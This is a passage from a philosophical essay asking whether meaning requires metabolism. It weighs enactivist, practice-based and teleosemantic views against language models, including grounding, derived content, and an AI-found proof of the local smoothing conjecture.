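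About 66 percent of clicks were on the other person's cursor, 23 percent on the shadow and 11 percent on the fixed object. A single touch from the shadow felt the same as a touch from the person. But when two people touched each other, both felt it and turned back, so they kept meeting. Someone who touched a shadow turned back alone, because the shadow's owner had felt nothing and moved on. This difference in the interaction explains much of why people clicked on each other more often than on the shadows.

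Froese reports simulations in which interaction also shaped an agent's movements, sensations and body. These simulations and the experiment make it credible that social contact can give individuals abilities they would otherwise lack. But turning back towards another person is very different from judging that 7 is prime. Froese acknowledges that enactivists still have to explain how participatory sense-making leads to reflective thought.

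### Linguistic bodies

Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and De Jaegher attempt that explanation in their book *Linguistic Bodies* (2018). They distinguish three dimensions of a human body: the organic body, which metabolises; the sensorimotor body, which has skills and habits; and the intersubjective body, which takes part in interactions. Each has its own norms, and these can conflict, as they do in the corridor.

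On their account, language develops out of people's efforts to manage such conflicts. Some acts need two people. If I hold out a cup, I have not given it until somebody takes it. A community gradually establishes shared ways of inviting, completing and correcting these acts, and its members learn to take turns as speaker and listener. Eventually a person can take both roles at once and talk to themselves. People also make others' ways of speaking their own, which Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher call incorporation.

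This account suits arithmetic well. A teacher tells a child who thinks that 91 is prime to try dividing it by 7. Later, faced with 119, the child silently says "try 7" and finds that it is 7 times 17. The child is now applying a standard learned from someone else to private thoughts, and that standard has nothing to do with staying alive. But the account explains this through teaching and correction, and doesn't show that the teacher or the child has to metabolise to take part in them.

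### Identities beyond metabolism

Enactivists can also answer the hunger striker case by widening what counts as something to lose. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the main developments in this branch of enactivism as extensions of, and perhaps departures from, the original theory of autopoiesis. They centre this branch on autonomy, which a network of processes, such as a self-sustaining habit, can have without being a metabolism.

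A political identity might be another. Sands's refusals strengthened his fellow prisoners' commitment, and their commitment helped him to keep refusing. Eating would have been good for his body, but he would have lost the identity he was trying to preserve, that of a man who would not give in.

This is a plausible account of why the strike mattered to him. It also weakens the case for metabolism, because he gave up his metabolism to try to preserve something else. If an identity of this kind can make things matter, enactivists need a further argument that it could not do so in something that had never been alive. Some of them leave the possibility open. According to Schlicht, in *Sensorimotor Life* Di Paolo and two co-authors describe the challenge for robotics as creating agency directly at the level of sensing and moving, without the biological foundation. They think no robot has yet achieved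 this.

Even a wider notion of stakes does not distinguish 7 from 11. A mathematician might lose a reputation by making a mistake about either.

### Content from shared practice

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that bacteria have content. In *The Natural Origins of Content* (2015), Hutto and the philosopher Glenda Satne argue that content begins with shared practices in which people can use public symbols correctly or incorrectly. This seems circular if people need thoughts with content to set up a practice. Hutto and Satne reply that animals can be directed at things, and can respond to one another, without content. Social animals that copy one another and discourage deviation could then develop norms, and eventually symbols, without first having thoughts that were true or false.

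Their reply removes the circularity only if correctness can arise from conformity. A whole class that agrees 91 is prime is still wrong, and a student who disagrees with everyone else may be right. The practice therefore has to include a way to correct the whole group, such as a method of division that its members accept even when they dislike the answer.

Hutto and Satne's theory may also be too strong. In 1992 the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen and put a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. The natural description is that they expected two dolls, and that this expectation was false when only one appeared. Hutto and Satne have to describe the babies' expectation, and that of a dog that expects food in an empty bowl, without attributing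 content to either.

Thoughts about primes are a better case for them, because practice clearly helps determine what these thoughts are about. In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, as many others did until the early twentieth century. Mathematicians now define primes to exclude 1. A student who says today that 1 is prime is wrong, but Goldbach was not, because he used the word in another accepted sense. This difference doesn't require any difference in their metabolism.

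The change of definition affected what "prime" means, not which numbers divide which. Protevi (2014), in *Extending the DSC paradigm*, reports a stronger proposal by John Stewart, that even basic human categories such as identity and equality are relative to social practices. The example of Goldbach doesn't support a claim that strong. Seven stones couldn't be divided into two equal piles without breaking one even before anyone had a word for seven.

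The practice view also faces the quus problem. A community has added only finitely many numbers, so its past answers also fit some rule that gives different answers from addition for numbers nobody has tried. Defenders of the practice view therefore have to appeal to more than past answers, such as the definitions people give and the reasons they accept when they correct one another. Philosophers still dispute whether these are enough, but practices do at least include them, whereas metabolism involves no definitions or corrections.

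### Does practice need metabolism?

If social practice determines which content a thought has, metabolism may be only a background condition for having thoughts at all. Chess players have to breathe, but their breathing does not determine whether a move is checkmate. Metabolism can still affect how people think. LMU's *Considering metabolism in cognitive models* gives the example of thick nerve fibres, which are faster than thin ones but carry less information per unit of energy. But the speed of a thought about 7 does not change which number it is about.

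Enactivists usually want a closer connection between life and mind. Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, discusses Thompson's thesis that life and mind share basic principles of organisation, and that mind enriches the principles of life. This thesis may be true without making metabolism necessary for mind, just as birds and aeroplanes share principles of flight although aeroplanes have no feathers.

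A more promising argument is that nobody can really take part in a practice without caring about getting things right, and that only living things can care. The first premise is plausible, since a student indifferent to every contradiction is not really doing mathematics. The second needs much more support. A student may care about a mark, a teacher's opinion or the contradiction itself, and none of these threatens the student's life. Froese treats survival as the first value, from which others could develop. But an ability can come to serve purposes unrelated to its original one. Writing in Mesopotamia, for example, seems to have begun as a way of keeping accounts, and people now also use writing for poetry.

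Every human who has taken part in mathematics has had a metabolism, but they have all had DNA and parents too, so this record alone does not show that metabolism is what matters. Whether language models take part in practices like mathematics is also disputed. To show that metabolism is necessary, enactivists would have to identify some part of giving and taking corrections that a participant without a metabolism could not do.

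## A language model: a system with no metabolism

A language model has no metabolism, and nothing it does keeps its hardware in working order. Yet it can write a proof, use a proof checker's report that one step fails, and write a better proof, which looks much like accepting a correction in mathematics. If metabolism is necessary for meaning, the model does all this without meaning anything by its words. Otherwise, something else might make the words meaningful to the model as well as to its readers.

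### How a model produces its next word

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. In each layer, a step called attention adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" a probability of 95 percent. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

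In training, the model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, and an algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters to make the actual token more probable. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has over 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning then adjusts a model's parameters further, for example towards answers that human raters prefer. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. While the model is in use, only the text and the temporary numbers it computes from the text change.

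An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. When the model writes a request to search the web or run some code, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. The program can also save the model's notes and add them to its text the next day. The agent's behaviour then depends on its past mistakes, even though its parameters have not changed.

### Learning without acting to stay alive

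*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues including Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark, treats both brains and language models as generative models, which predict what comes next. They learn differently, however. An organism's model has to control the actions that keep the organism alive, so it must capture how those actions change what the organism senses, and every action tests it. A language model learns passively, from text that people wrote. The paper argues that acting on the world is essential to genuine understanding.

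Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, add that organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the condition of their own bodies. An organism's model of the world therefore includes what is good or bad for the organism. A language model, by contrast, cannot select the text it is trained on.

Evidence that understanding requires learning by acting does not show that the actions must keep the learner alive. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves describe a digital sports coach that could learn which advice works by predicting how players perform. The coach would learn by acting, even though it has no body and its survival is not at stake. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error messages does something similar. If acting is valuable because it tests predictions, survival seems unnecessary, because a player's sprint time tests the coach's prediction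 equally well whether or not the coach's existence depends on the result.

Suppose a company runs two identical agents and gives one of them something to lose. The first agent pays for its computing from an account funded by customers' fees, and the company deletes it when the account is empty. The second runs free of charge. Both write that sugar dissolves in water. The risk of deletion might explain why customers matter to the first agent, but it would be strange if the word "sugar" were about sugar only in that agent's sentence.

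### Goals from outside

Jaeger (2023) bases his argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* on agency. Like the enactivists, he holds that an organism's self-production gives it a goal of its own, which is to stay alive. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people. Even when a model learns from unlabelled text, its designers have chosen its objective, which is to complete phrases. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm either acts on somebody's behalf or does not act at all.

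Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and they have to work out what their problems are, while algorithms live in a "small world" of explicit, well-defined data. He says that a language model doesn't have a model of the world, because its model is its whole world, and that the patterns it finds in text mean nothing beyond the text.

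The argument about goals is weak here for the same reason it was weak for robots, since breeders gave sheepdogs many of their goals. It also concerns agency, and a person can use words meaningfully for someone else's purposes. A court interpreter translates what the witness chose to say, for reasons the court supplies, and still knows what the words mean. Jaeger could answer that the interpreter, unlike the model, has goals of her own. That is true, but it doesn't explain how her goal of staying alive makes the word "defendant" refer to the defendant.

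The idea of a small world described the models of 2023 better than it describes an agent that searches the web. Such an agent receives all its information as well-defined tokens, but that information can still be vague, incomplete or false, just as a newspaper story can be even though it is printed in well-defined letters.

### Voltages and their interpreters

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation is a description of a physical process, not something matter does by itself. In his view, the description needs a "mapmaker", a being with experiences who divides continuous physical change into a finite set of meaningful states. For example, a voltage in a chip may drift from 2.0 to 2.1 volts without changing the computation, because the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol.

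To show that physics alone does not determine which computation is happening, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a sequence of voltages. The sequence could represent a melody, the same melody played backwards or a list of share prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others.

Lerchner argues that sensors and motors do not remove the need for a mapmaker, and he calls the contrary belief the transduction fallacy. In a robot, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltage into a number. The control program handles only numbers, and motors turn its output back into force. Bishop and Nasuto point out that this argument closely follows Searle's answer to the robot reply. Unlike Searle, though, Lerchner concedes that a robot solves the referential part of the symbol-grounding problem, because its symbols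 correspond to things outside it. He denies that the robot has experiences.

Matter can sort physical differences into classes without the mapmaker his argument requires. A cell's ribosomes respond in the same way to slightly different copies of the triplet AAG, and the next transistor in a circuit responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts. This matters for content because a symbol has to be a symbol before it can be about anything. The melody example also depends on isolating the device. If a stock exchange's price feed drives the voltages and a trading program acts on them, reading them as share prices fits their causes and effects much better than reading them as a melody.

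Lerchner gives two more reasons to think that meaning needs experience. One is that a group of similar data points is not the concept of red unless its owner has experienced red. But a woman blind from birth can use the word "red" to talk about red without knowing what it looks like. She is right if she says that ripe tomatoes are red, and would be wrong if she said it of ripe bananas.

The other is that the meaning of a symbol has no causal effect in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would do so even if the symbol referred to nothing. This seems right, but a nerve cell also fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner replies that experience in an organism is itself a physical state, and so can cause things. That reply assumes the organism's physical states have their meaning in a way that a chip's cannot, which is the point in dispute.

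### Consciousness and the hieroglyph copier

Lerchner cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, who argue that consciousness may depend on the biological processes that keep organisms alive. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) go further in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*. They treat experience as a basic feature of reality, and a living, self-producing body as the necessary physical sign of a subject who has it. They would unplug an AI that begged for its life to keep a premature baby's incubator running if there were only enough power for one.

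These theories address who can feel, not what symbols are about. They imply that a language model's words have no content only if we add the premise that content requires consciousness. Many people find this premise natural, but the theories do not establish it, and neither would the discovery that every conscious being is alive.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness is not enough to give a symbol meaning for the one who produces it, so even a conscious model might mean nothing by its words. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier.

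The example is convincing, though it leaves open whether consciousness is necessary. Krzanowski thinks the copier lacks commitment to the content of the signs, meaning that they cannot be right or wrong for the copier. He finds no mechanism for such commitment in present language models, because training adjusts them to produce probable text rather than true text. But he does not explain what produces it in people. He says only that the particular biological or social route doesn't matter, so he gives no reason to think it requires a metabolism.

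### Reference through other people's words

Few people have been near enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that people can still think and talk about it because they learned the word from others. In Saul Kripke's influential account of names, a speaker picks up a name from other speakers, who picked it up from others, in a chain that leads back to the person named. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb is therefore still thinking about Einstein.

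The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains when they learn from text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this view. It objects that training uses internet posts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which, not as statements about anyone, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. The comparison is not entirely fair, because training leaves the model able to use "Einstein" much as people do, while counting a word doesn't teach anyone to use it.

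A more serious difficulty is that Kripke's own account requires a listener to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Models have this intention if it is just a tendency to follow other people's usage and accept correction. But if it is a thought about the person named, it already has content, so inherited reference cannot fully explain how a model's states come to have content.

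On his blog, Skywritings, Harnad also objects that people can ground a word indirectly, through other people's descriptions, only if they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. Otherwise each definition leads only to more words they don't understand, as in the Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who has never seen uranium can understand a description of it partly because they have handled other metals, but a model trained only on text has no such experience. The objection is weaker against a model that also learns from images or controls a robot, although Searle would say that a camera only gives it more symbols.

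Krzanowski rejects inheritance for a different reason. A model trained on grammatical nonsense would also produce fluent text, so he thinks training transmits statistical patterns, not meaning. His example shows that fluency is poor evidence of meaning. But a child who grew up hearing only grammatical nonsense would presumably learn to speak it fluently too, and we don't conclude from this that ordinary children inherit no meanings from their parents.

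*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes that the intentions of a model's designers can also give its words reference. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" can display a truth without having intentions, because people designed it to show the temperature. A bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer, even if nobody at the bank has ever thought about him. ChatGPT's sentences can likewise be true or false because people built it to answer questions correctly. An identical program that arose by accident would not state truths. This is a reasonable account of the model's sentences, but the content it gives them is derived from the designers' intentions.

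### Training as a source of function

Coelho Mollo and Millière try to show that a model's states can have content of their own. They call the difficulty the vector grounding problem, because modern models compute with vectors rather than the symbols Harnad had in mind. They distinguish five ways writers use the term "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to |
|---|---|
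| Referential | Things in the world |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of sensations and movements |
| Relational | Other words |
| Communicative | The common ground between speakers |
| Epistemic | A body of knowledge |

They argue that only the referential kind is relevant to the problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees, but holds that they have not solved it.

To separate reference from sensation, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns from complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do, and predicts the next moment. It would connect the word "hammer" with a hammer's weight and the movement of swinging one, but it would never have touched a hammer. Like a text model, it would have learned from other people's records. They conclude that having senses and a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

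Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions instead. The first is that the model's states carry information about the world, and there is evidence that they do. Researchers have used the internal vectors of text-only models to predict, better than chance, the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. After seeing examples of colour words paired with numerical colour codes, GPT-3 produced good codes for colour words that were not in the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not treat such correspondences as sufficient, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

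The second condition is that training has given the states the function of carrying this information. Next-word prediction is a doubtful source of such a function because it rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning on human ratings is more promising because, if raters prefer correct answers, training tends to preserve states that help the model get the facts right. A state preserved for tracking Australia's capital would then be wrong if it led to the answer "Sydney". This account applies teleosemantics to a network and requires no metabolism.

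The content of such a state remains uncertain, because raters reward answers they believe. If most raters thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney". So we could say that the state's function is to track the capital, or that it is to track what raters think. If an automatic test replaces the raters, the state's function might be to pass the test, and a program can pass every test and still contain an error. The same kind of uncertainty applies to a bacterium's sugar receptor, so it is not a special reason to deny that the model's states have content.

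The stronger objection is that the function belongs to the people who trained the model. The sheepdog shows that an artificial origin does not settle this by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states would understand anything.

Luciano Floridi, who proposed the zero semantic commitment condition with Taddeo, takes a different view in an article with Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé. According to Balani and Panda's *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), the three argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because the models work with symbols that people have already grounded. This follows from Taddeo and Floridi's condition, since a model's training text is full of meanings that people put there.

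But that condition was designed for theories of how meaning first arises. It would be a poor test of who has meaning now, because a student who learns the word "uranium" from a teacher also starts with a symbol that somebody else has grounded. So Floridi, Jia and Tohmé could be right that language models don't show where meaning comes from, and a model's states could still have some meaning.

### Planck and the cost of error

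Unlike most of these arguments, Balani and Panda's leads to a prediction about what a language model will be able to do. They argue that present models cannot make the kind of scientific leap that the physicist Max Planck made in 1900, because being wrong has no consequences for the models.

Planck wanted to explain how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the energy would keep rising with frequency, so that the total would be infinite. Planck instead assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

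E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. At high frequencies one unit is so large, compared with the energy that heat makes available, that few exchanges take place, and the total stays finite.

Balani and Panda say that Planck could not have reached his assumption of discrete energy by induction, because a formula without it already fitted the data. He could not have deduced it either, because the classical premises treated energy as continuous. He needed abduction, which means proposing a new explanation for a surprising result. They argue that a system can abandon a basic rule in this way only if keeping the rule becomes physically more costly as the error grows. This is a version of energetic coupling, which a model with fixed parameters lacks.

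Planck hardly fits Balani and Panda's condition. The infinite energy existed only in the theory, and there is no reason to think that his brain used more energy on an infinite discrepancy than it would have on one of 2 percent. The costs they mention are his years of failed attempts and the opposition that Ludwig Boltzmann faced for defending atoms. These were real, but neither is a physical cost of computation that rises with the size of an error. A computer that searches for years without success also uses a lot of electricity.

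Their account also simplifies the history. In October 1900 Planck was responding largely to new measurements at low frequencies, where the formula he had been defending failed. Physicists began to speak of the "ultraviolet catastrophe" at high frequencies only in 1911.

Balani and Panda offer a short proof of their claim about models. The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities depends only on the parameters, the text so far and a setting that controls randomness. They infer that the entropy cannot depend on whether a question goes beyond the training data. This does not follow, because going beyond the training data is a feature of the text. Similarly, a smoke alarm's reading can depend only on the air and still differ between clean air and smoke. In August 2026 they also cited Gamal Eldin's entropy measurements, which Gamal Eldin later stopped treating as evidence of decoupling.

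They do propose a fair test, but they have not run it. The test is to build hardware that uses more energy to correct larger errors and see whether it produces better hypotheses.

### The proof of the local smoothing conjecture

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. By the day after the models found the proof, it had also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

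Balani and Panda limit their claim to the physical sciences, so the proof does not refute it. Planck changed the assumptions of his theory, whereas a proof works from accepted ones. But finding a proof also involves revision in response to error. A mathematician usually has to guess which intermediate statement would lead to the result, try to prove it, and abandon it if it turns out to be false. If software can do this without using more energy for larger errors, Balani and Panda need to explain why a physicist could not respond to a contradiction in the same way.

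The proof also bears on Pezzulo, Parr and Friston's suggestion that learning only from human-made data may limit a system to what people already know, because nobody knew a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. They could answer that a model which also learns from its own attempts at problems is no longer a passive learner. That would be a good answer, but the improvement would then come from acting and getting results, which a model can do without a life to preserve. Jaeger's position is harder to test, because he accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks.

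The result shows that a system without a metabolism can solve mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, but it does not show that any state of the system is about waves. Lean checks that each step follows the rules, and it would accept the same proof from a prover whose states had no content. Searle in his Chinese room could in principle produce the proof by following a rulebook.

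A model may have a better claim to content in mathematics than anywhere else. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the meaning of words like "and" and "or" consists entirely in their relations to other expressions, so a model that learns those relations may learn their full meaning. Perhaps the same is true of "prime", though not of "sugar", which names a substance. People can't touch the number 7 either, so a model's lack of a body is less of a disadvantage in mathematics. A model can also be clearly wrong in mathematics. If the proof checker Lean rejects a step, the step has failed, even if the company and its users wanted it to succeed. People chose the axioms and rules that Lean applies, but human mathematicians also learn their axioms and rules from others.

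The model may not care whether its proof is right. To use this as an objection, a defender of metabolism has to show that someone who proves a theorem about waves without caring about it has proved nothing about waves. A bored mathematician who finishes a proof only to meet a deadline seems to be a counterexample.

### The content of a written proof

A printed copy of the proof has no metabolism, has nothing to lose and cannot do anything, but nobody would call it meaningless for those reasons. Those who deny that the model has meaning can explain this by saying that the printed proof has derived content, which it gets from the people who use the symbols.

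This explanation still holds when a model wrote the proof, even though we usually think of a proof as expressing its author's thoughts and on this view the model had none. Derived content doesn't require anybody to have had the thought first. If a pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, its display is still true or false, because people have already settled what the digits mean and how they combine. Mathematicians have likewise settled what the proof's symbols mean, so a new arrangement of them has a meaning before anyone reads it. We can therefore deny that the model means anything and still accept that it has written a meaningful and correct proof.

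*Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi) takes meaning to be independent of conscious awareness of it, and concludes that language models understand what they write. Its example is that once Évariste Galois had introduced the mathematical idea of a group, the idea had consequences that neither he nor later mathematicians had yet thought of. This is a good reason to think that mathematical truths don't depend on anyone being aware of them, but it doesn't explain how particular marks come to express those truths. If waves happened to arrange pebbles on a beach into the shape of a proof, the pebbles would still get their meaning from whoever read them as symbols.

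The idea of derived content applies less well to the states inside the model. People have agreed on a meaning for the word "Canberra" but not for the model's vectors. Researchers had to discover by experiment which numbers indicate where a city is, because engineers had not assigned them. By contrast, the vending machine's makers and users wanted its state Q to detect quarters.

A critic could say that a model's vectors get their content from the model's general purpose of giving correct answers. Their content would then depend on what training shaped them to do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière propose, and the remaining dispute would be whether a function that comes from training can be the model's own. The critic could instead say that the vectors have no content and merely carry information, as tree rings do. But unlike a tree, which doesn't use its rings, a model can use its vectors to work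 out that Canberra is south of Brisbane, and altering them might well make it put Canberra in the wrong place.
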